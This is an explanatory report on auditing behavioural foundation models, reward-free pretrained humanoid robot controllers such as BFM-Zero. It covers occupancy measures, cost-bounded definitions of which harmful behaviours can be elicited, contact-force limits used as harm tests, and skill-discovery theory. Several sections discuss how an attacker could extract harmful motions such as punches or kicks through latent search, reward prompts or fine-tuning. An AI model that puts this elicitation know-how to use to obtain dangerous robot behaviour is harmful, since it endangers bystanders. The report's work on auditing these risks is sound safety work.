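# Auditing the untested behaviours of controllers pretrained without rewards

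## What a controller learns when no task is set

A behavioural foundation model (BFM) is a controller for a robot or simulated body. It goes through its main training without a task, then carries out many tasks on request. Engineers have usually trained a separate controller for each job, using a score for how well it does that job. A BFM is a single network with one extra input, a list of numbers that selects its behaviour.

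*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested such a controller on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. Without retraining between requests, the robot sat down, crouched, walked backwards with its arms raised and held a T-pose, none of which was its training task. It also tracked fighting moves. Other users could make different requests, so an auditor might ask what else the controller will produce, how much effort each behaviour takes to obtain, and which behaviours could hurt someone. Because the network's weights are fixed after training, the answers for a given body and surroundings exist before anyone names a task, and the auditor can try to estimate them.

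### States, actions and the vector that selects a behaviour

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains controllers by trial and error. A state describes the body at one instant, for example with the pelvis 40 centimetres off the floor, the knees bent, the torso upright and no forward speed. In BFM-Zero's simulator, the state consists of 463 numbers. The physical robot has only 64 measurements of its joints, its rotation and the direction of gravity, plus a short history of them. An action is what the controller sends to the motors. For the G1, each action is a set of 29 target joint positions, sent 50 times a second. "Left knee to 60 degrees" could be one component of an action. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, for example "when the torso tips forward, put a foot out".

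A reward is a number attached to a state, and is one way to express what somebody wants. For example, a reward for crouching could be one point whenever the pelvis is below half a metre and zero otherwise. The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.98 and 50 steps a second, a point received one second from now is worth about 0.36 of a point received immediately.

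The latent vector, z, is a list of numbers that selects a behaviour. *CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026), which builds on BFM-Zero, uses 256 numbers, scaled so that the vector always has length 16. All possible vectors therefore lie on the surface of a sphere in 256 dimensions. One point on the sphere makes the G1 hold a T-pose, and another makes it walk backwards. A user can derive the vector from a motion to imitate, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise, and the network receives the same kind of input in each case.

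The controller has no way to reject a request, because every point on the sphere selects some policy. When Li and colleagues requested a pose that the G1 could not physically reach, the robot settled into a natural posture close to it.

### Return as time spent

Add up the discounted rewards along a run, average over runs, and the result is the expected return, the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises:

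$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t)\Big]$$

At each step, the expected reward is a sum over states: the probability of being in the state, times the reward there. Swapping the two sums moves the reward to the outside:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s} r(s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The inner sum is nearly the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ) turns the inner sums into shares that total one:

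$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s)\, r(s)$$

Take a robot that stands for a tenth of its discounted time and crouches for the rest. Its occupancy is 0.1 on standing and 0.9 on crouching. With γ = 0.98 the factor in front is 50, and the crouching reward gives a return of 45. Now keep the policy and swap the reward for one that pays a point in every state where a fist passes head height faster than three metres a second. This robot scores zero. A different policy that spends 4% of its discounted time in such states scores 2. (Papers on BFMs mostly use an unnormalised version, the successor measure, which drops the factor 1 − γ and starts from a particular state and action. For continuous bodies the sum becomes an integral.)

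The reward enters only at the last multiplication. Do and colleagues describe this as separating how a policy moves from how much reward it gains. Training can therefore focus on where each policy takes the body, without using any reward, and any reward can be applied afterwards. This makes BFMs convenient, but it also creates the audit problem, since the fist reward and the crouching reward go through the same sum.

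Some harms don't fit the formula. Occupancy doesn't record the order of events, so a policy that lets go of a box and then steps back can have the same occupancy as one that steps back first. A reward can also depend only on what the state contains, and BFM-Zero's state covers the robot's own height, pose, rotation and velocities. A reward for "hit the bystander" therefore can't be written, but one for "fast fist at head height" can, and whoever sends the request can make sure a bystander is there.

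### Three routes to a family of policies

In skill discovery, the agent computes its own reward during training, for instance one that rises when its skills are easy to tell apart. The latent vector labels a skill, and nobody decides beforehand which behaviour a given vector will produce. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model*, list seven methods that use such rewards and mark none as having run on a real humanoid. They warn that these methods often produce unsafe or impractical motions in bodies this complex.

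Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains a family of policies and learns to predict which states each will visit over the long run. Given a new reward, it computes z, the vector that selects a policy, without further learning or planning. Most humanoid versions, including BFM-Zero and its predecessor Meta Motivo, use a forward-backward (FB) representation, a learned factorisation of those visits that links rewards to policies. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained Meta Motivo with the help of unlabelled motion-capture recordings (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2024).

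Imitation-based motion models learn from recordings of human movement. In *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) first trained a simulated agent to copy such recordings. They then distilled it into a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative network that compresses behaviour into a latent code and reconstructs actions from it. During distillation they hid random parts of the command, eventually hiding each element with probability one half, so that the finished network accepts partial commands, such as a walking speed alone. Their robot performed a butterfly kick with no further training.

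Researchers use the name BFM in a narrow and a broad sense. According to Yuan and colleagues, it began with FB work, where it meant an agent trained on reward-free experience that returns a nearly optimal policy for a wide class of rewards without more learning. They extend it to any foundation model that controls an agent after large-scale pretraining on behaviour, which includes all three routes. For an audit, a definition in between works best: an agent pretrained without task rewards that returns a policy for many tasks that users specify afterwards. The model of Zeng and colleagues is a borderline case, because the agent it learned from maximised a reward for copying clips. But nobody had labelled the clips with the tasks users would later set, and the same question arises of what else the controller can do.

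### Why the intended tasks are a poor sample

Researchers evaluate these controllers mainly for competence. Li and colleagues tested BFM-Zero in simulation on 175 motions and 10 poses outside its training set. On the real robot, they used three families of reward, for walking and turning, wrist height, and pelvis height. Do and colleagues used 41 reward prompts. These tests are a sensible way to measure competence, but they leave out unwanted behaviours by construction, and they are few compared with the family of behaviours the controller can produce.

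How much of the family an evaluator has tested depends on whether one counts latent vectors or distinct motions. If an evaluator tests a thousand latent vectors in 256 dimensions and generously lets each represent everything within 60 degrees of it, the tests cover less than one part in a hundred trillion of the sphere. That figure overstates the problem, because very different vectors may produce nearly the same motion. Human recordings also bias the family towards ordinary human movement, and Li and colleagues say that the scope of BFM-Zero's behaviours depends on the motions used in training. One could therefore reasonably hold that the family is narrow and that a good spread of everyday tasks covers most of it.

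Training data are hard to rely on as a guide to what a controller can do. Lindahl (2025), in *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, reports that when a researcher shoved a robot running BFM-Zero, it ran a few steps and caught its balance, which the team had not trained it to do. *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to handling boxes, and its controller carried boxes from one height to another, although the training recordings included no such carry. Both behaviours are welcome, but a reader of the training data would have missed them.

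Even an intended request needs more than one test. BFM-Zero computes the vector for a reward from a random batch of stored states. When Li and colleagues repeated this for one arm-raising reward, they got visibly different behaviours. For a locomotion reward, a few of the repetitions scored very badly. Behaviour can also depend on the surroundings. In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a controller depth sensing so that the same vector would produce different step heights, postures and contacts on different ground. An auditor can therefore infer rather little about such a controller's behaviour on stairs from a pass on a flat floor.

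Different requests can also produce the same behaviour. Zeng and colleagues point out that a user can obtain forward walking with a velocity command or with a reference motion. An evaluator who checks or blocks a behaviour under one type of request may therefore leave it available under another. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the field has no comprehensive way of evaluating BFMs. They would like one that mostly covers generalisation, adaptability and robustness, with safety as one item among several.

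### Harm on request and harm by accident

A controller of this kind can do harm because someone asked for the harm, or because someone asked for something else.

Requested harm is injury or damage that the user specified. Ordinary research already includes movements that could cause it. Lindahl lists boxing among the skills robots practise under BFM-Zero. Han and colleagues blended a boxing vector with an approach vector while the robot was on its way to pick up a box, only to demonstrate a style of movement. Their kicking task rewards well-aligned, hands-free impacts that speed the box towards a target while the robot keeps its balance, and the controller succeeded in 70% of simulated trials. None of this harms anyone in an empty laboratory. Han and colleagues trained and tested the kick on boxes, so it is unknown whether it would work as well on anything else.

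The robustness that makes these systems attractive may also help them carry out harmful requests. Partway through the carrying task, Han and colleagues pushed the simulated robot's pelvis down with 2,000 newtons for 0.3 seconds, enough to make it fall. It got up and finished in 89.3% of trials, against 94.3% without the push. A planning-based rival finished in 1.3%. The ability to recover comes from the controller rather than the particular reward, so the robot would presumably also recover while carrying out a harmful request, though they did not test this.

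A harmless request can lead to accidental harm. Li and colleagues bolted a 4-kilogram weight to the G1's torso and requested a pose on one leg. Using the latent vector that the standard procedure returned, the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better vector, leaving the network unchanged, and found one that let the robot hold the pose for more than 15 seconds. Tonghe Zhang, who worked on the robot tests, told Lindahl that other humanoids "flail violently" when they lose their balance, which endangers people nearby, and that the team set out to change this. Lindahl reports that they largely succeeded, but her article is a university news item and gives no rates.

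The newest systems leave more of the motion to the controller, which leaves more room for accidents. *S-BFM* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) specifies only a target posture, a place and an arrival time, and the controller determines everything in between. Its inputs describe the robot's own body, its estimated position and the goal. It has no camera or map, so if a user requests "standing by the door in three seconds", the route takes no account of a person in the way. In simulation, the controller reached 74.6% of fixed goals, with an average final position error of 26 centimetres, which is a lot if the goal is next to somebody.

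Requested and incidental harm need different measurements and remedies. For requested harm, an auditor should measure how many labelled states, demonstrations, trials or hours of computation a person needs before the behaviour appears reliably. For incidental harm, the auditor should measure how often it occurs during ordinary requests in ordinary surroundings. Even a low rate matters if people send thousands of requests a day. Restricting who can send rewards or vectors may stop a requested punch, but it doesn't prevent incidental harm by a robot carrying a weight on its back.

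The cases can overlap. Someone who knows that a loaded G1 topples when it stands on one leg can ask for that stance beside another person, and a filter that checks requests would not flag it. It therefore makes sense to record what the user asked for and what happened separately for each finding.

### The systems in question

Meta Motivo controls a simulated humanoid, so an auditor can run any number of trials on it without breaking anything. BFM-Zero runs on the physical G1, and Li and colleagues also demonstrated it on the Booster T1 humanoid. Successors followed quickly in autumn 2026. Han and colleagues ran a box-handling controller on a real G1 in a motion-capture workspace, using a 0.7-kilogram box. Wang and colleagues also used a real G1 for their depth-sensing controller, while Yang and colleagues moved to the full-size AGIBOT A3. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Lu, 2026) presents an imitation-based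 motion tracker that copes with uneven terrain and recovers from 99.3% of falls. When a command makes no sense in the current surroundings, this tracker again does not refuse it, but follows it on a "best-effort" basis.

Copying a behaviour space from one robot to another now takes little compute. Pretraining like BFM-Zero's takes more than a hundred GPU-hours per robot. Do and colleagues froze the G1's latent space and taught an encoder to reproduce it for three other humanoids in under one GPU-hour, with about ten more to train the controllers that act on it. All 41 reward prompts transferred. A vector found to be harmful on a G1 may therefore also be harmful on every robot that shares the space, and an auditor's list of vectors to check may be useful on those robots too.

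Few humanoid robots work among the public so far. In *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型 推动人形机器人迈向真实作业*, a Beijing newspaper report on another general-purpose humanoid controller, 赵 (2026) writes that the great majority of humanoids are still in laboratories and exhibition demonstrations, and expects factories and hazardous sites to adopt them well before homes do. There are therefore probably few accident records from everyday use, and for now we have to estimate what these controllers can do by examining the controllers themselves.

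## Defining the behaviours to be counted

The claim that a robot "can punch someone" might mean that one latent vector in a million produces a punch, or that any customer can make the robot punch by uploading a short clip. An auditor needs a definition that separates these cases. There doesn't seem to be a published protocol for auditing BFMs yet, so the definition below borrows from audits of other AI systems and from robot safety. Nobody has tried it on these controllers.

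### A definition that includes the cost

The elicitable set contains the behaviours that somebody can obtain to a stated standard, within a stated cost, in a stated environment. In symbols:

$$E(c,\tau)=\{\,b\in\mathcal{B} : \text{some } p\in\mathcal{P} \text{ has } \mathrm{cost}(p)\le c \text{ and } \Pr[h_b(\xi)=1 \mid p,e]\ge\tau\,\}$$

- $\mathcal{B}$ is the auditor's list of behaviours, and $b$ is one of them, such as hitting a standing adult's chest too hard.
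- $\xi$ is the trajectory, the full record of one run, and $h_b$ is the predicate, a test that returns 1 if the run contains the behaviour and 0 otherwise.
- $p$ is a procedure for obtaining the behaviour, for instance "try a thousand random vectors and keep the best". $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of procedures that the audit permits.
- $e$ is the environment, meaning the robot, its load, the floor, and the people and objects nearby.
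- $\tau$ is the share of runs in which the behaviour must appear, and $c$ is the budget.

The probability includes chance variation in both the procedure and the run. BFM-Zero can return different behaviours for the same reward, so the auditor should repeat the whole procedure, not just replay its best result.

The budget limits labels, demonstrations, episodes, computation and access, and a procedure must stay within every limit. A larger budget or a lower τ can add behaviours to the set but never remove them. For requested harm, an auditor might set τ at 0.8, because an attacker wants reliability. For accidental harm, the permitted procedures are ordinary requests, and even a τ of one in ten thousand may be too high.

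The definition has a loophole, because every behaviour in the repertoire can be produced with very little effort by typing in the right 256 numbers. The auditor should therefore permit only procedures that start from a description of the behaviour, and should count the effort spent on every failed attempt. Once somebody publishes a harmful vector, though, the behaviour does become very easy to produce, so it makes sense to record the effort of finding a behaviour separately from the effort of repeating it.

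### How much effort still counts as "already can"

Zero-shot methods are supposed to return a policy without "substantial computation", but the field never settled how much is substantial. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, propose a reference point called instant extraction. A method has this property if the cost of obtaining a policy doesn't grow with the number of policies the model encodes. An FB model computes its vector for a reward r as

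$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,]$$

Here ρ is a distribution of stored states and B(s) is a list of features that the network has learned for each state. The model multiplies each state's features by its reward and averages the results. The amount of computation this takes doesn't depend on how many behaviours the model encodes.

Other methods search through the encoded policies when a request arrives. These searches need more computation as the number of policies grows, but they only select behaviours that the model already represents. Di Ventura and colleagues place them in a "fuzzy region" beyond instant extraction. They exclude fine-tuning and planning from zero-shot learning altogether, since both can produce policies that the model did not encode.

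Instant extraction is a sensible way to classify algorithms, but an auditor can't use it as a safety boundary because it concerns how the work scales, not how much work there is. Averaging over a hundred thousand states qualifies even if a person has to label every state by hand, while a search that doesn't qualify might finish in an hour. Setting no limit doesn't work either. With enough fine-tuning, a large enough network can probably learn most things its body physically allows, so "the model can do it" would be true of almost everything. The claim needs to specify a limit on the work allowed to produce the behaviour.

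Evaluators of language models have the same problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases the effort of an evaluation on what a motivated bad actor would put in, but concedes there is no clear point at which to stop. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of academic AI evaluations, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about one testing configuration.

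### From a random vector to new weights

The table sets out five ways of obtaining a behaviour, roughly from the least access to the most.

| What the person supplies | What the person must be able to do | Who plausibly can |
|---|---|---|
| A random z | Send raw vectors and watch the result | A user or outside researcher, if the interface accepts vectors |
| One goal state or demonstration | Submit a pose or clip in the robot's format | An ordinary customer |
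| A reward evaluated on stored states | Run the model's encoder over a batch of states | A company with the developer's software, or anyone with a downloaded model |
| A score for each of a few episodes | Send vectors, reset the robot and try again | A company or hobbyist with a robot or simulator |
| A reward or data for fine-tuning | Change the network's weights | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights |

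The order is only approximate. A programmer may find it easier to write a one-line reward than to record a clean demonstration, and the reward needs no robot time. Latent search needs robot or simulator time but does not change the weights. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi et al., 2025) found that it improves substantially on the zero-shot policy within a few episodes, and the experiments in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) gave such methods 300 episodes. Fine-tuning belongs in the table because attackers can do it, but the auditor should list the resulting behaviours separately, since the frozen controller may not be able to produce them.

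Discussions of AI audits usually sort access into three levels. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the model's owner as the typical holder of white-box access, which includes weights and training data. A company that deploys somebody else's model has grey-box access to logs and settings, and an outside regulator has black-box access to inputs and outputs. For a BFM, "black-box" is too vague, because it covers both a robot that offers customers ten named motions and a robot that accepts any 256 numbers as input. Only the second lets a customer explore the repertoire.

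An outside auditor may also have less access than an attacker. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access might suffice for minor updates or low-risk models, with deeper access for large jumps in capability. If a BFM's weights are public, an auditor who can only send poses cannot test most of what a determined user could try.

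More testing can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the target model, number of queries and size. For estimating unfairness in simple classifiers, the number of queries and auditor size mattered more than access to the model's internals. For detecting whether a developer had swapped in false answers, access was decisive. Nobody has measured this trade-off for BFMs, but an auditor who is refused the weights could reasonably ask for more simulator time.

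### Turning harm into a measurement

The auditor uses a harm predicate to score runs, and the person making the request never needs to see it. The predicate can therefore cover harms that a BFM's reward can't express. For example, an auditor can put a simulated bystander beside the robot and record the force on the bystander's chest, or check the order of events in a run.

For contact, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, use a safety margin:

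$$\rho_F(t) = 1 - \frac{F_c(t)}{F_c^{\max}}$$

The numerator is the contact force at time t, and the denominator is the force allowed for that person in that situation. A negative margin is a violation, so a predicate returns 1 if the margin falls below zero at any time during the run. The same form works for pressure, acceleration or transferred energy.

The limits come from industrial safety work. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's social accident insurers, sets the maximum clamping force at 65 newtons for the face, 110 for the abdomen and 140 for the chest or hand. Except on the skull and face, the limits double for a free impact, in which the person can recoil. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, kept the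 existing contact limits. The limits are cautious, since DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* ties them to the onset of pain or of minor injury, such as swelling or a small bruise.

Suppose an auditor simplifies this to a limit of 140 newtons for every contact. A robot that pins somebody's face to a wall with 100 newtons then passes with a margin of 0.29, when the correct margin is 1 − 100/65, or −0.54. A brief 200-newton bump to the chest fails, although the limit for a free impact there is 280. If the auditor also forgets to restrict the limit to contact with people, a 35-kilogram robot violates it every time it stands on one leg, because it presses on the floor with about 340 newtons. Checking only force can also miss a violation. A clamping force of 60 newtons is within the limit for the chest, but through a tool tip of a quarter of a square centimetre it produces 240 newtons per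 square centimetre, twice the pressure that DGUV allows on the breastbone.

Speed near a person needs similar care. Zanella and colleagues model a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring is the person's soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the two masses move together, and the spring holds the kinetic energy that they have lost. Setting that energy equal to the most the tissue can store at the permitted force gives

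$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v_{\max}^2=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}, \qquad v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

where $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot part and the body part, and k is the stiffness of the tissue. Take a robot fist with an effective mass of 3 kilograms and a human forearm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre. If the arm can recoil, the force limit is 320 newtons and the fist may arrive at about 1.5 metres per second. If the arm is against a wall, the force limit halves, the arm can't move away, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.46. The same punch at one metre per second is therefore harmful in one place and acceptable in the other. A predicate for speed should include the person's position and what is behind them.

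Entry to a forbidden zone is defined geometrically, but the auditor has to decide which parts of the robot count. A predicate that tracks only the pelvis misses an arm reaching over a barrier. For damage to the robot itself, *SafeFall* (2025), a study of protective falling, measured the peak force between the robot and the ground, the peak force in its joints, and the number of joints pushed past their limits. Its protective controller cut the peak ground force by 68.3% compared with an ordinary one. "The robot fell" is therefore a poor predicate for damage, because the peak ground force in one fall can be three times that in another.

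The limits were written with factory arms in mind. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 10218-1:2025 excludes consumer robots and service robots that interact with the public. The standard does now require manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is close to the purpose of an audit of requested harm. IEEE (2025) observes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without active balancing. ISO's standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, is still a committee draft. Because the tissue limits describe people, they should also apply to humanoids. But the usual estimate of a robot's effective mass, half the moving mass plus the payload, may not hold for a humanoid that topples onto someone.

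### Reachable, not found, or unreachable

A behaviour is reachable if the auditor has a procedure that produces it often enough within the budget. One such procedure is enough to show this, and the resources it uses are an upper bound on what the behaviour requires, since a more efficient procedure may exist. The auditor should confirm the success rate on fresh runs, because the best of a thousand vectors will score higher in the search that selected it than in later runs. Twenty successes in twenty fresh runs support a true rate above 86% with 95% confidence, which is enough for τ = 0.8 but not for τ = 0.9.

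If the search fails, the report should give the verdict as "not found at this budget" and list the procedures, the number of episodes and the environment. Goyal and colleagues describe the best audit performance they measure with given resources as a lower bound, since a different method might do better with the same resources. Similarly, a failed search by one method is weak evidence that a better method would also fail. No number of failed samples can prove that the behaviour is absent, because the sphere of vectors is continuous.

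To show that a behaviour is unreachable, the auditor needs an argument that covers every vector, and the easiest such arguments rely on hardware limits. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a new category in ISO 10218-1, the Class I robot. Its moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, its tool point moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and it can exert at most 50 newtons. The machine stays within these limits without help from its safety functions. Such an arm can't clamp a face with more than 65 newtons, whatever policy it runs and however much that policy is fine-tuned.

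Even this verdict covers only the force of sustained clamping. For an impact with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, the collision formula gives a peak of about 150 newtons on a face that can't recoil. A sharp tool could also exceed the pressure limit even when the force is within its limit. The verdict is little help with humanoids, since Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall outside Class I because the mass of the base counts too.

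### The cost without the pretrained model

Suppose a search of a pretrained controller finds a damaging kick in one GPU-hour. The controller saves an attacker 99 GPU-hours if training the same kick from scratch takes a hundred, but saves nothing if training from scratch also takes one. The auditor should therefore measure the GPU-hours needed for both the search and training from scratch, using the same robot, simulator, predicate and τ, and report the two figures together.

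*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this comparison more formally, to distinguish eliciting a stored ability from teaching a new one. The method measures, in bits, how much predictive information a model absorbs from its training examples. It encodes the examples one by one as the model learns, then subtracts the code length the finished model would have needed from the total. Roughly, a model that already stores the ability should have less to absorb. The theory concerns predictors, and applying it to controllers would take further work, but comparing labels, episodes and GPU-hours addresses the same distinction.

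The baseline has to be a serious attempt to produce the same behaviour without the pretrained model. A badly tuned training run would make the model look more dangerous than it is, and so would ignoring alternatives that involve no learning, such as a scripted arm swing or a human with a remote control. For some harms, the baseline takes almost no effort. For example, someone could make a humanoid fall on a person by cutting its power while it leans over them.

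Which cost matters more depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should care mostly about the difference, since attackers can use the alternatives anyway. A hospital deciding whether to let visitors send requests to its robot should care about the absolute cost, because a visitor who can make the robot in front of them punch doesn't need to train another. In both cases, the attacker's cost should exclude the original pretraining, because the developer has already paid for it.

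## What skill discovery stores

How hard it is to obtain a behaviour depends on what pretraining left in the network. Skill discovery is the easiest of the three training routes to analyse, because researchers have proved which behaviours an idealised version stores and which it omits. Most humanoid BFMs use other methods, but the proofs still help an auditor because they show how a complete list of a model's skills can omit behaviours that somebody could obtain with little extra training.

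### A reward for being recognisable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, an early method that researchers still use as a baseline. It trains a controller together with a discriminator, a second network that looks at a state and guesses which skill produced it. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill label z at random, with every label equally likely.
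2. Let the controller act with that z for a whole episode.
3. In each state, pay the controller more if the discriminator gives the correct label a higher probability.
4. Train the discriminator to guess better, and train the controller to earn more.

The reward in step 3 is

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where q(z|s) is the discriminator's probability for the correct label and p(z) is the chance of drawing it. With six skills, p(z) is 1/6. A discriminator that can only guess blindly also gives 1/6, so the reward is zero. At 90% confidence the reward is about 1.69, and at certainty it is 1.79. If two skills both make the robot stand still, the discriminator confuses them and both earn little. If one of them starts to crouch, both earn more.

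This procedure approximately maximises the mutual information between states and skills, which is the amount that seeing a state reduces uncertainty about the skill:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z,s}\big[\log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is constant because the labels always come from the same distribution. H(Z|S) depends on the true probability of each skill given a state, which takes too much computation to calculate, so DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate instead. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the estimated ones, which measures how poorly the estimates approximate the true probabilities and is zero only when they match. The controller raises the right-hand side by reaching distinctive states, and the discriminator narrows the gap as its estimates become more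 accurate.

DIAYN also rewards the controller for acting randomly. A skill with noisy movements is recognisable only if it stays far from the states that other skills visit, so the noise pushes the skills further apart.

In simulation, a two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. Some skills solved standard benchmark tasks although the agent had never received the benchmark's reward. The half cheetah could also learn to fall because a fallen body is easy to recognise and the objective has no term for whether anyone would want the behaviour.

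A model can have many more labels than behaviours. An older method also learned how often to draw each label, and Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues found that it soon drew only a handful. DIAYN avoids this by drawing every label with equal probability, but several labels can still produce the same motion. The number of skills the discriminator can tell apart is roughly *e* raised to the average reward, so an average of 1.1 means about three skills, even if the model has fifty labels.

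### From postures to distance

Once the discriminator can recognise every skill, the controller can earn almost no more reward, however small the differences between skills are. Fifty crouches at slightly different heights could earn nearly the full reward. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found that DIAYN with continuous labels taught a simulated four-legged "ant" to hold various postures without walking. Shrinking all the differences between states by the same factor doesn't change the mutual information, so the easiest solution is often a static one.

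Their method, LSD, rewards travel. It learns a function φ that maps each state to a point in the same space as z, and pays the controller for moving in the direction of z:

$$r_z(s,s') = (\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z, \qquad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le d(x,y)$$

Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the displacement from the first state to the last. The constraint on the right prevents the network from raising the reward arbitrarily by inflating φ, so the controller has to move the body a long way, as measured by the distance d, to get a high reward. The behaviours that training finds therefore depend on d.

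LSD uses the straight-line distance between states. This favours large movements of the robot's own body, which are easier than moving anything else. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced CSD, which replaces the straight-line distance with a learned one that is larger for changes the current skills rarely produce. The reward for a movement shrinks as it becomes easy, so the agent turns to harder ones. In a simulation of a robot arm beside an object, DIAYN and LSD learned only to move the gripper, while CSD learned to push the object in many directions.

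*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) defines the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. This definition also works with camera images, where pixel differences mean little. METRA was the first skill discovery method to find varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images alone.

These objectives suggest where an auditor should look first. A model trained with DIAYN probably contains odd stances and falls, one trained with METRA probably contains fast travel into places where the robot shouldn't be, and one trained with CSD probably contains forceful contact with objects. *COLLIE* (2026) warns that distance-maximising methods like these can lead to unnecessary or even unsafe exploration.

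A robot can also cover a lot of ground with few behaviours. *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* gives the example of a quadruped that covers a wide area just by rolling in different directions. METRA also treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions, using the shorter of the two. If a robot can knock a vase off a table in a second but can never restore it, the broken vase counts as one second away, so METRA gives no extra credit for damage merely because it is irreversible.

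### Work since 2024

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, showed that METRA learns φ by approximately maximising a lower bound on mutual information. METRA's controller maximises a similar bound that omits a term discouraging exploration. They used this result to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which performed about as well as METRA on most of six simulated tasks. When they restored the omitted term, CSF failed to discover skills on the ant. They say it is unclear how to scale the method to settings with many objects or incomplete observations.

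Newer methods mostly modify METRA. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) keeps METRA's training procedure and its distance in time steps, but builds the symmetries of the environment into φ. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents GenDa, which found meaningful skills for a simulated dog and fish where METRA, CSF and DIAYN failed. So if one method finds no interesting skills for a body, the limitation may be in the method. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) drops the separate pretraining phase and learns skills alongside the task. Its agent is not a BFM as defined here, because the task shapes its skills from the start.

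### The corners of what a body can do

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out which behaviours mutual-information methods store. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy, the share of time it spends in each state. With three states, the point (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) is a policy that spends 90% of its time in the first state.

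If two occupancies are possible, so is every mixture of them. One can toss a coin at the start of each run to choose between the two policies, and a single ordinary policy can also give the same average result. The possible occupancies therefore form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with corners and no dents. The return is a weighted sum of an occupancy's coordinates, so some corner always gives the highest return, though other points may tie with it. Conversely, every corner gives the highest return for some reward. For an auditor this means that, for any harm that depends only on the state, some corner produces as much of it as the body can.

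Mutual information is the average KL divergence from each skill's occupancy to the average occupancy of all the skills:

$$I(s;z)=\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s))\big]$$

Training can always increase this by moving probability from a point inside the polytope to the corners. Every learned skill therefore sits at a corner and is optimal for some reward, although that reward could favour an unwanted behaviour such as falling over.

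At the optimum, all the learned skills are equally far from the average, and no other policy is further away. This limits the number of skills. If there are |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free coordinates, since its coordinates must add up to one, and the shared distance is one more unknown. Each skill supplies one equation, so |S| skills determine all the unknowns, and another skill would fit only by coincidence. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine exclude such coincidences by assuming that the corners are not "concyclic", and conclude that training finds at most |S| distinct skills.

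There can be far more corners than skills. A deterministic policy chooses one of |A| actions in each state, so there can be up to |A|^|S| corners. With ten states and four actions, there are at most ten distinct skills but up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding labels or making z continuous only produces duplicate skills.

### Two skills in a three-state world

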